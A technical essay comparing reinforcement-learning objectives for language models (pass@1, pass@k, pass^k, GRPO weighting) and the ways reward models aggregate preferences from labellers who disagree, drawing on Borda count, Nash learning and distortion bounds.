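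Other benchmarks show a similar gap. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agents five times each on 108 long professional tasks. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial and fail across runs. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. However, their consistency score for a task with success rate $p$ is $(2p-1)^2$, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect 1, and one that succeeds 90% of the time gets 0.64. A model that begins to solve a formerly impossible task therefore looks less consistent at first.

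None of these studies traces the gap to the training objective. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note that standard methods maximise expected success, but the causes they test are randomness, unclear instructions and changes of plan. Rewriting the instructions to state what counted as success raised GPT-5's rate of succeeding three times in a row from 45.4% to 57.6%, without retraining. Removing randomness from token selection helped two smaller models and hurt a third. Rabanser and colleagues observe that calibration and safety have improved more than consistency, and suggest that developers deliberately optimised for the first two. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, propose that repeated measurements could guide reinforcement fine-tuning towards consistency.

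The expectation may not be the main cause. On any single task, raising the success rate $p$ also raises $p^k$, so the two criteria conflict only when improving one task means improving another less. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. Ten more percentage points on either task add the same amount to mean success, but for pass^8, moving from 90% to 100% is worth about 44 times as much as moving from 50% to 60%. Training for pass^8 would therefore favour tasks the agent can nearly do already and neglect harder ones.

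A developer could train for pass^8 by rewarding a set of eight attempts only if all of them succeed. Until somebody compares that with ordinary training, the evidence on how much of the reliability gap comes from maximising the expectation is graded "theorem only". The comparison would need many attempts, as CVaR does, because few sets would earn any reward. On a task that the agent solves half the time, only one set in 256 would.

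## Success on one attempt and success on many

Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually reads one answer. A firm that uses a model to write software can generate a hundred versions of a program, run its tests on each and keep one that passes. The chatbot's deployer needs a high pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The firm needs a high pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, its pass@k on that problem is

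$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Under pass@k, unlike pass^k, failed attempts cost nothing once one has succeeded.

The two criteria can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose a test has two problems. One policy, Narrow, solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Another policy, Broad, solves each 40% of the time. Narrow has the higher average pass@1 (0.45 against 0.40), but Broad has the higher average pass@8 (0.98 against 0.50).

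### How much each problem counts

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular training methods maximise objectives of the same form:

$$J_h(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(p_\theta(x))\big],\qquad \nabla J_h=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h'(p_\theta(x))\,\nabla p_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the chance of a correct answer to problem $x$, and $h$ is an increasing function. On a single problem, maximizing $h(p)$ raises $p$ for every such $h$. With many problems, the derivative $h'(p)$ determines how much each problem counts in the update.

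These methods sample $M$ answers to a problem, give answer $y_i$ a weight $Z_i$, and move the parameters along the average of $Z_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$. The choice of $Z_i$ determines $h$.

Plain REINFORCE (1992) sets $Z_i$ to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Since $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, the expected update is the sum of $\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over all correct answers, which is $\nabla p$. So $h(p)=p$, and the method maximises pass@1.

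Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and averages the gradient of the log-probability over the correct ones. With many samples, this gives $\nabla p/p$, the gradient of $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. With few samples, all $M$ answers may be wrong, and the program then skips the step. The exact weight on $\nabla p$ is therefore $(1-(1-p)^M)/p$, which never exceeds $M$.

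GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1 the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so in a large group the expected update is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big)$$

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, reach the same result and note that it leaves out GRPO's clipping and its KL penalty. The weights are:

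| Objective | $h(p)$ | Weight at p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success (pass@1) | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, many samples | $\log p$ | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO, large group | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| pass@8 | $1-(1-p)^8$ | 7.5 | 0.06 | about 10⁻¹³ |

GRPO's weights are high when the model's success rate p on a problem is near 0 or near 1. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the advantages behind these weights as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct answer and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. At p = 0.01, a rare correct answer gets about +10 and each wrong one about −0.1. At p = 0.99, a rare wrong answer gets about −10. A small gain on a problem the model almost always solves therefore counts as much as the same gain on one it almost never solves, which suits neither the chatbot nor the software firm.

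The division can also reverse a ranking. Averaged over the two problems, $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ is 1.37 for Broad and 1.25 for Narrow, so GRPO's objective ranks Broad higher although Narrow has the higher mean. This holds only for large groups. With eight answers per problem, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces no correct answer in 92% of groups, and then every advantage is zero. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups gives such a problem a weight of about 2.6, against 1.9 at p = 0.5, and Narrow again scores higher, 0.93 to 0.86. So the number of answers per problem is part of the objective, although developers mostly think of it as a matter of noise and cost.

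Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any increasing $h$ over plain $p$, because if a model is flexible enough, every such $h$ has the same optimum, which is to solve every problem every time. They compare the debate over GRPO and REINFORCE to arguing about which of two standard losses is better for classification. The choice of $h$ matters only when problems compete, so that a policy can't have both Narrow's success on the first problem and Broad's on the second. In practice problems do compete to some extent, because they share the same parameters and training stops long before reaching the optimum.

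Some developers have changed the weights. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, report that GRPO is still widely used and that variants such as Dr. GRPO simplify it. Without the division by the standard deviation, the weight returns to 1. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyse another change, multiplying GRPO's advantages by $1-p$, which they consider effectively equivalent to a sampling rule used for the Kimi 1.5 model. This changes the weights at the three success rates in the table to 10, 1 and 0.1, much closer to the pass@k weights.

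### Whether single-attempt training narrows what a model can solve

If training raised $p$ on every problem, pass@k would rise for every k. Pass@k can fall only if $p$ has fallen on at least one problem, and at large k the change depends mainly on problems where $p$ is very small. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but if it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, the chance is 2.5%.

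*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. On mathematics, the trained models did better on a single attempt (k = 1), but the base models overtook them at between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, one of the test sets, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at k = 128. To see whether the base models were just guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions the base model already had, but doesn't add new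 ones.

The usual explanation is a loss of diversity. Training reinforces the answers that the model samples, so a common line of reasoning is reinforced more and becomes even more common. This does harm when it displaces a different line of reasoning that another problem requires. It does no direct harm on the original problem, because pass@k depends only on the total probability of a correct answer, however few forms that answer takes.

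Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this over time in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two difficult test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Their explanation follows from the weights. If one answer in eight to a problem is correct, the estimated $p$ is 1/8 and pass@256 is already practically 1. More training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but it can lower $p$ on others.

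They then updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. On difficult benchmarks, this raised pass@256 above the base model's, whereas training on problems with higher success rates lowered it, with larger drops at higher rates. This is good evidence that the weighting of problems matters, graded "trained language model in an experiment". The test isn't perfectly clean, because an update from eight wrong answers can only discourage what the model wrote and can't reinforce a success.

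Chen and colleagues also dispute the conclusion that RLVR adds nothing new. During ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, though a larger number stopped being solvable. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects to pass@k because it gives credit for right answers reached by wrong reasoning. When both the reasoning and the answer had to be correct, the trained models did better than the base models at every k. This objection matters less for the software firm, since a program is unlikely to pass thorough tests by luck.

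*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) tested whether the curves really cross, requiring statistical support for both an early gain and a later loss on the same problems. Of nine public models tested at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. Token limits also distorted the comparison, because base models give long, rambling answers. With an 8,000-token limit, one base model reached the limit in 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for its trained counterpart.

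Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens:

| Trained model | Lead over base model at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 points | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

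The crossing therefore occurs in some models but not all, and it is small. Tests that find no crossing may have missed one, though. By Yang's own estimate, the test of ProRL at 16,000 tokens had only a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the size the data suggested. In controlled runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3,000 problems, all four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

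The losses were very uneven. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Among the hard problems that training helped, most improved several-fold, but on 2 to 3% of the problems the base model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. These problems accounted for the whole late loss. The model usually failed to recover even when Yang started it off with up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

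*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that researchers still debate whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. A deployer mostly doesn't need to settle that debate. The software firm cares whether a trained model solves more problems within the number of attempts the firm will pay for, and by Yang's figures the model usually does when that number is ten or fewer.

### Training directly for pass@k

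Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, change the rewards so that training maximises pass@k for any chosen k. The model writes $n$ answers, of which $c$ are correct. If we drew k of them at random, the chance of getting at least one correct answer would be

$$\rho(n,c,k)=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is an unbiased estimate of pass@k. A correct answer then earns $k/n$, and a wrong one earns $\frac kn\,\rho(n-1,c,k-1)$, its share of the credit for sets in which some other answer succeeds. With $n=16$ and $k=8$, if one answer is correct, it earns 0.50 and each wrong one earns 0.23, so training strongly favours the correct one. If eight are correct, each earns 0.50 and each wrong one earns 0.4999, so the model learns almost nothing from the problem.

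Walder and Karkhanis trained two models with several values of k and tested them on new problems. The percentages solved were:

| Model and task | pass@1, trained with k = 1 | pass@1, trained with k = 8 | pass@8, trained with k = 1 | pass@8, trained with k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, programming | 37.7 | 35.8 | 55.1 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 55.4 | 59.0 |
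| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 67.4 | 63.6 | 71.1 | 76.8 |

In all four rows, each deployer does better with the objective that matches their criterion. The formula predicts this reversal, trained models showed it, and the runs differed only in k, so this is one of the clearest cases of an aggregation rule changing which policy wins. The grade is "trained language model in an experiment". The standard errors, from three runs each, are 0.5 to 0.9 points, so the gains in pass@8 are more certain than some of the losses in pass@1. Each extra attempt should add no more to pass@k than the one before, but in the Llama figures for programming with k = 1, the second attempt adds 0.07 points and the next two add 1.77. Noise could explain this if the figures come from separate samples.

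On very hard tasks, training for pass@k can also improve success on a single attempt. On puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, ordinary training of Gemma 2 stalled at a pass@1 of 2%. Training with k = 8 brought pass@1 to 27% and raised pass@16 from 8% to 45%. Walder and Karkhanis think the pass@k objective improved exploration, so that the model found more solutions to learn from. On mathematics, they also trained a model with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model had a higher pass@k for every k above 1 than one trained with k = 1 throughout, with no loss in pass@1.

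Training for pass@k stops working when successes are too rare. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Training on them for pass@k solved fewer than ordinary training did, and a larger k made the results worse. Pass@k weights these problems most heavily, as the table of weights shows, but the weight doesn't help unless the model produces a correct answer. When it does, pass@k training shrinks the gap between the reward for that answer and the reward for the wrong ones. Giving the model the opening of a human solution worked better, because it let the model finish some of the problems and later solve them without the help.

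### Why pass@k training can lower pass@1

As with pass^k, training for pass@k can conflict with training for pass@1 only when problems compete. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trace the conflict to shared parameters. Two prompts interfere negatively if a small update that raises success on one lowers it on the other, which happens when

$$\langle\nabla p_\theta(x),\,\nabla p_\theta(x')\rangle<0$$

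Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time, and a training update changes these rates to 87% and 6%. Average pass@1 falls from 0.475 to 0.465. Average pass@8 rises from 0.668 to 0.695, because eight attempts still almost always solve the easy problem. Training for pass@8 would make this update, while training for pass@1 would make the opposite update.

In general, the pass@k update lowers pass@1 (to first order) when

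$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[k(1-p_\theta(x))^{k-1}\,a(x)\big]<0,\qquad a(x)=\langle\nabla p_\theta(x),\,\nabla J_1\rangle$$

where $J_1$ is average pass@1. The average of $a(x)$ itself can't be negative, so a conflict requires the hard problems, which carry the large weights, to pull against the rest.

Barakat and colleagues measured this for two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on competition mathematics. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they kept 464 problems that it nearly always solved and 86 that it rarely solved. The average of $a(x)$ was positive, but it became negative when weighted by the pass@k weights. They left out problems of medium difficulty, which made a conflict easier to find, and used gradients from only the last hidden layer.

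In a more realistic experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for pass@8 in five separate runs and tested it on 500 new problems. The last column shows how closely the two gradients align, where 1 means they point in the same direction and a negative number means they conflict.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Alignment of the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
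| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Pass@1 fell by 2.4 points while pass@8 rose by about 1.7. The gradients were already in conflict by step 125. Walder and Karkhanis's comparison suggests that the objective probably caused much of the fall in pass@1, but the experiment can't show how much because it has no matching run trained for pass@1. The role of interference is less certain. Testing it would require removing the conflicting problems and seeing whether pass@1 stopped falling.

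Training on easy problems can also interfere with learning hard ones. When Qu and colleagues mixed easy problems into ordinary training on hard ones, the model improved quickly on the easy problems but ended up solving fewer hard ones than a model trained only on hard problems.

### Choosing for a deployment

Mean success is the natural objective for a deployer who shows people the first answer. If single-attempt training stalls because the problems are too hard, it is worth trying a larger k at first and then lowering it to 1. Barakat and colleagues point out that pass@1 often matters even where retries are possible, because time and money are limited and many requests have answers that can't be reliably checked.

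Training for pass@k suits a deployer who will make k attempts and can tell which one is right, as with formal proofs or well-tested code. In Walder and Karkhanis's experiments, the best k for training was generally the k used in testing. The check must be very accurate, because pass@k training concentrates on problems where most answers are wrong. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, and the deployer keeps the first accepted answer. On a problem that the model solves on 1% of attempts, only 34% of accepted answers are right, and making more attempts doesn't change that share.

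Whichever objective a developer chooses, an average score can hide problems that the model used to solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems the base model solved but the trained model no longer does. A firm that samples many answers could then use the base model for some of them. With 64 attempts, the base model would have a more than 99.9% chance of solving the AIME problem that ProRL's model never solved.

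## Preference labels averaged over people who disagree

A reward model gives each reply a single score, even when the people who labelled its training data would disagree about the score. Some want short answers and others want detailed ones. Some want the model to refuse a request that others consider harmless. Fitting one set of scores to everyone's choices settles these disagreements by a rule the developer may never have chosen. The fault lies in this aggregation rule, because every label can accurately record one person's preference.

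### What a single reward represents

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two replies' scores determines how often labellers prefer one to the other. The developer fits the scores $R$ by minimising

$$L(R)=-\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\log\sigma\big(R(x,y^+)-R(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen reply in each label and $y^-$ the rejected one. Nothing in the loss identifies who gave the label. Suppose a share $p$ of the labels for one pair favour A, and let $d=R(A)-R(B)$. The average loss on that pair is $-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$. Its derivative is $\sigma(d)-p$, so the best fit is

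$$d=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $p$ is 60%, the gap is 0.41. That could mean everybody has the same weak preference for A, or that 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the fitted reward as that of a "mythical user".

Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, and that we can measure how much each person values each answer (their utility) on a common scale. People choose with some noise, so a person whose utilities for the two answers differ by $g$ picks the one they prefer with probability $\sigma(g)$.

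| Majority's gap (for A) | Minority's gap (for B) | Average utility of A minus that of B | Share of labels for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.05 ≈ 46% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4 | 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.02 ≈ 54% |

With a gap of 1 for the majority, who prefer A, and 3 for the minority, who prefer B, the labels and average utility both favour B. If both gaps grow by 1, the labels favour A, but average utility still favours B. The majority's rate of choosing A rises from 73% to 88%, while the minority's rate of choosing B rises only from 95% to 98%. Because these rates can't exceed 100%, a very strong preference adds hardly more to the labels than a fairly strong one.

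Training then amplifies this narrow lead for A, as it does with sycophancy. With a KL penalty of strength 0.05, a model that starts by giving A and B equally often ends up giving A about 95% of the time.

### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse the case with any number of answers. They call anything that influences the labels but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", and the labeller's identity is one example. They prove that preference learning then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn answer $z$:

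$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y\succ z)\big]$$

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each $R(y)$ is zero, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(R(y)-R(z))\big]=B(y)$$

The left side is the same increasing function of $R(y)$ for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Ernst Zermelo had already published the identity in 1929 in a paper on ranking tournament players.

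Borda count can depart from average utility even when people choose without noise and the majority agrees with the average on every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with three answers, here called Bold, Mild and Plain:

| | Bold | Mild | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility to 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility to 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
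| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda score | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Bold has more than twice Mild's average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to either of the others. Mild still gets the highest reward, because 90% of people prefer it to Plain.

The winner depends on how often Plain appears in the comparisons. If Plain makes up less than a quarter of the sampled answers, Bold wins. Language models tend to write the same answer in many slightly different wordings, so the number of paraphrases can affect which answer gets the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to near-duplicates, but somebody has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as one.

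Many developers collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks answers by how many others they beat. Bold then wins because it beats both other answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning ranks answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. This condition fails when some answers are more divisive than others, as Bold is. In general, no method can recover average utility from such comparisons. Suppose half of people prefer B by 3 units of utility and half prefer A by 1. The labels split evenly, and B has the higher average utility. If half prefer B by 1 and half prefer A by 3, the labels also split evenly, but A has the higher average.

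Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Bold would win if just over a sixth of its supporters claimed to prefer Plain to Mild. Misreporting would raise average utility in this example, but it need not in other cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues offer no evidence that labellers have misreported their preferences to change the outcome.

### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness labels

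Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on reward models built from Llama-2-7B. Their data came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some labellers chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They then used the models to score 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. Each pair had one safe and one harmful reply. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher, and how often it agreed with people about which of two replies to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

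| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

With pooled labels, a very helpful but harmful reply can outscore a refusal. The model in the last row predicts a probability for each of ten possible scores, and the researchers ranked replies by the 1st percentile of that distribution. This cautious rule gives a low rank to replies that do well by one standard and badly by the other. Ranking by the same model's average score favored the harmful reply 32.1% of the time, so the improvement came from the cautious rule.

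The experiment nearly isolates the effect of the aggregation rule, and its grade is "trained language model in an experiment". But the researchers had to create the hidden context by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. In the original data, most harmlessness labels came with prompts written to provoke harmful replies, so a reward model could use the prompt to predict which standard applied. The researchers also measured only which replies the reward models scored higher, and did not train a chatbot on the scores.

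### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues use an idea from voting theory, distortion, to measure how bad the loss can get. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person with a utility gap of $g$ picks the better answer with probability $\sigma(\eta g)$. A larger $\eta$ means more consistent choices. The distortion of a training method $f$ is

$$\operatorname{dist}(f)=\sup_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility under } f}$$

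A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, the method delivers only half of what was possible.

No method can avoid distortion if each person labels one pair. Take $\eta=4.6$, so that people pick an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 about 1% of the time. Suppose 2.3% of people value one particular answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 97.7% value that answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The small group's strong preference and the large group's weak one cancel, so the labels for every pair split 50–50 and give no clue to which answer is special. Its average utility is 0.023, and that of any other answer is 0.0098. If there are many answers, any method will probably miss it and lose a factor of about 2.34. The general formula for this lower bound is

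$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. Borda's distortion is at most the square of this, or about 5.5 at $\eta=4.6$.

Nash learning from human feedback matches the lower bound. It fits no reward, and instead looks for the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a random person prefers a reply from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. For large $\eta$, the results are:

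| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | η/2 | η/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between η and a multiple of η² | Can grow exponentially with η |

An example with $\eta=10$ shows where the exponential loss comes from. One person in 5,000 values answer Q at 1 and answers P and R at 0. Everybody else values R at 1, P at 0.1 and Q at 0. R is best, but the starting model hardly ever produces it, and the KL limit prevents training from making it common. That leaves P and Q. P's average utility is about 0.1, roughly 500 times Q's 0.0002. But Q wins 0.0245% of its comparisons with R, mostly because the few people who value Q prefer it to R, while P wins 0.0223%. If nearly all the labels involve R, the reward model scores Q above P, and training moves the model to Q.

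For this to happen, R must appear about 21,000 times as often as P or Q in the comparisons, although the model being trained almost never writes it. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from such mismatches. In their analysis, when the compared answers are drawn from the starting model's distribution, RLHF with clipped rewards has distortion proportional to $\eta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. A developer can largely avoid the worst case by collecting labels on answers from the model it is about to train.

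These results have the grade "theorem only". Measuring the distortion of a real chatbot would require people's utilities, which comparisons don't reveal.

### Other ways to combine preferences

Applied to Bold, Mild and Plain, the main alternatives give different answers:

| Rule | Choice | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF (Borda) | Mild | 2.8 |
| Majority label for each pair (Copeland) | Bold | 6 |
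| Nash learning | Bold | 6 |
| Maximin over groups | Plain | 2 |
| Personalised rewards | Each person's favourite | 7.1 |

Nash learning chooses Bold because a majority prefers it to each of the others. It can also handle cycles. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No answer beats both of the others, so Nash learning gives each one a third of the time. Developers find this balance by training the model against opponents generated from versions of itself, which is more complicated than maximising a fixed score. Nash learning does not help in the earlier example with gaps of 2 and 4, where it would choose A because 54% of labels favour it.

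Maximin objectives maximise the utility of the worst-off group. Gölz and colleagues describe methods that sort users into clusters, fit a reward model to each, and raise the lowest cluster's reward. In the example the result is Plain, and would be even if the smallest group made up 0.1% of people instead of 10%. Maximin also needs scores that are comparable between groups, which Bradley–Terry scores are not, because adding a constant to all of one group's scores leaves the fit unchanged but could change which group counts as worst off.

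The usual data may also contain too little information for such objectives. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per person, a population in which everyone is indifferent produces the same data as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under mild assumptions about the structure of people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish the two populations.

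A distributional reward model predicts both the average of people's scores and how much they vary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that such models were better than standard reward models at telling divisive pairs from pairs on which raters agreed, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The developer still has to decide how to use the predicted spread. Maximising a low percentile of the predicted scores resembles using CVaR, but over people instead of outcomes, and in the example it also leads to Plain.

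Personalised rewards avoid the compromise by following each person's own preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that if 60% of labellers like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the average will suit the 40% poorly. But there is seldom much data on any one person. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) divided 21 raters into two clusters and gave each cluster its own reward model, but accuracy rose only from 52.1% to 53.2% for one and 52.7% for the other. Guessing would give 50%, so the original model had learned very little. *PAFO* (2026) notes that a personalised reward model trained on everyone's data still tends to learn the majority's preferences, so it trains the model further on the minority's.

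Halpern and colleagues add that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Personalisation also doesn't settle questions that affect third parties, such as whether to help with a dangerous request.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) preserves the disagreement without sorting people into groups. It fits a small set of reward functions that together reproduce the observed split in the labels. A chatbot could then pick one of these functions at random for each reply. If it gave Bold 60% of the time, Mild 30% and Plain 10%, average utility would be 4.6. This is lower than if everybody got Bold, because many people would get an answer meant for somebody else.

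Another approach is to decide first which properties, or axioms, the rule must have. One of the weakest is unanimity, which requires that if everybody prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Borda count satisfies this, but Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a fitted reward model may not if it computes the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the best overall fit can get a unanimous pair wrong. *Differential Voting* (2026) builds losses that follow other voting rules, including Copeland. Copeland always chooses an answer that beats all the others if there is one, but at the expense of treating a 51% majority the same as a 99% one.

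### Whether average utility is the right standard

So far the standard has been average utility, which not everybody accepts. Siththaranjan and colleagues say it is well understood and has desirable properties for making decisions. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for students with low incomes. The chatbot learns from their labels to mention the grants less. Average utility would be higher if it did mention them, because the information matters a great deal to low-income students and only slightly inconveniences everyone else. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Borda count gives such preferences less weight.

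Gölz and colleagues consider high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient" for serving a diverse population. Halpern and colleagues illustrate what the average leaves out by comparing an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but somebody who cares about equality would choose the first. Multiplying utilities instead of adding them also favors the first (2 × 2 = 4 against 3 × 1 = 3).

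One defence of Borda count is that it favours compromises that few people strongly object to. Critics reply that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

Average utility also depends on comparing the strength of different people's preferences. With gaps of 2 and 4, B is better only if the minority's preference is twice as strong as the majority's. The labels measure strength only by how consistently people choose one answer over the other, and people can be very consistent about something trivial, as with the misspelled medical answer. A firm that only wants to please as many users as possible doesn't need these comparisons. By its criterion A is the right choice, and pooled labels with gaps of 2 and 4 lead to A. A public adviser on student aid would probably judge the Pell Grant chatbot differently from such a firm.

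### Telling disagreement from noise

This matters only if people really disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, two datasets with several labels per pair. In the samples they read, length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, while errors in the replies were a factor in 14% and 24%, respectively. Overall, more than 75% of disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. This suggests that people had reasons for disagreeing, but it doesn't prove that a rater would make the same choice again.

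*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) takes the opposite view and treats inconsistent labels as errors. It estimates that the share of wrong labels is small in some common datasets and nearly 50% in others. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) takes a middle position, treating labels as ranging from stable preferences to answers from people who had no preference.

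Showing the same people the same pair twice would be a direct way to tell whether they disagree or share a weak preference. In the example with gaps of 2 and 4, people would make the same choice both times in 86% of cases, if the noise is independent on each occasion. If everybody instead had the same weak preference, and it also produced a 54% share for A, the figure would be 50%.

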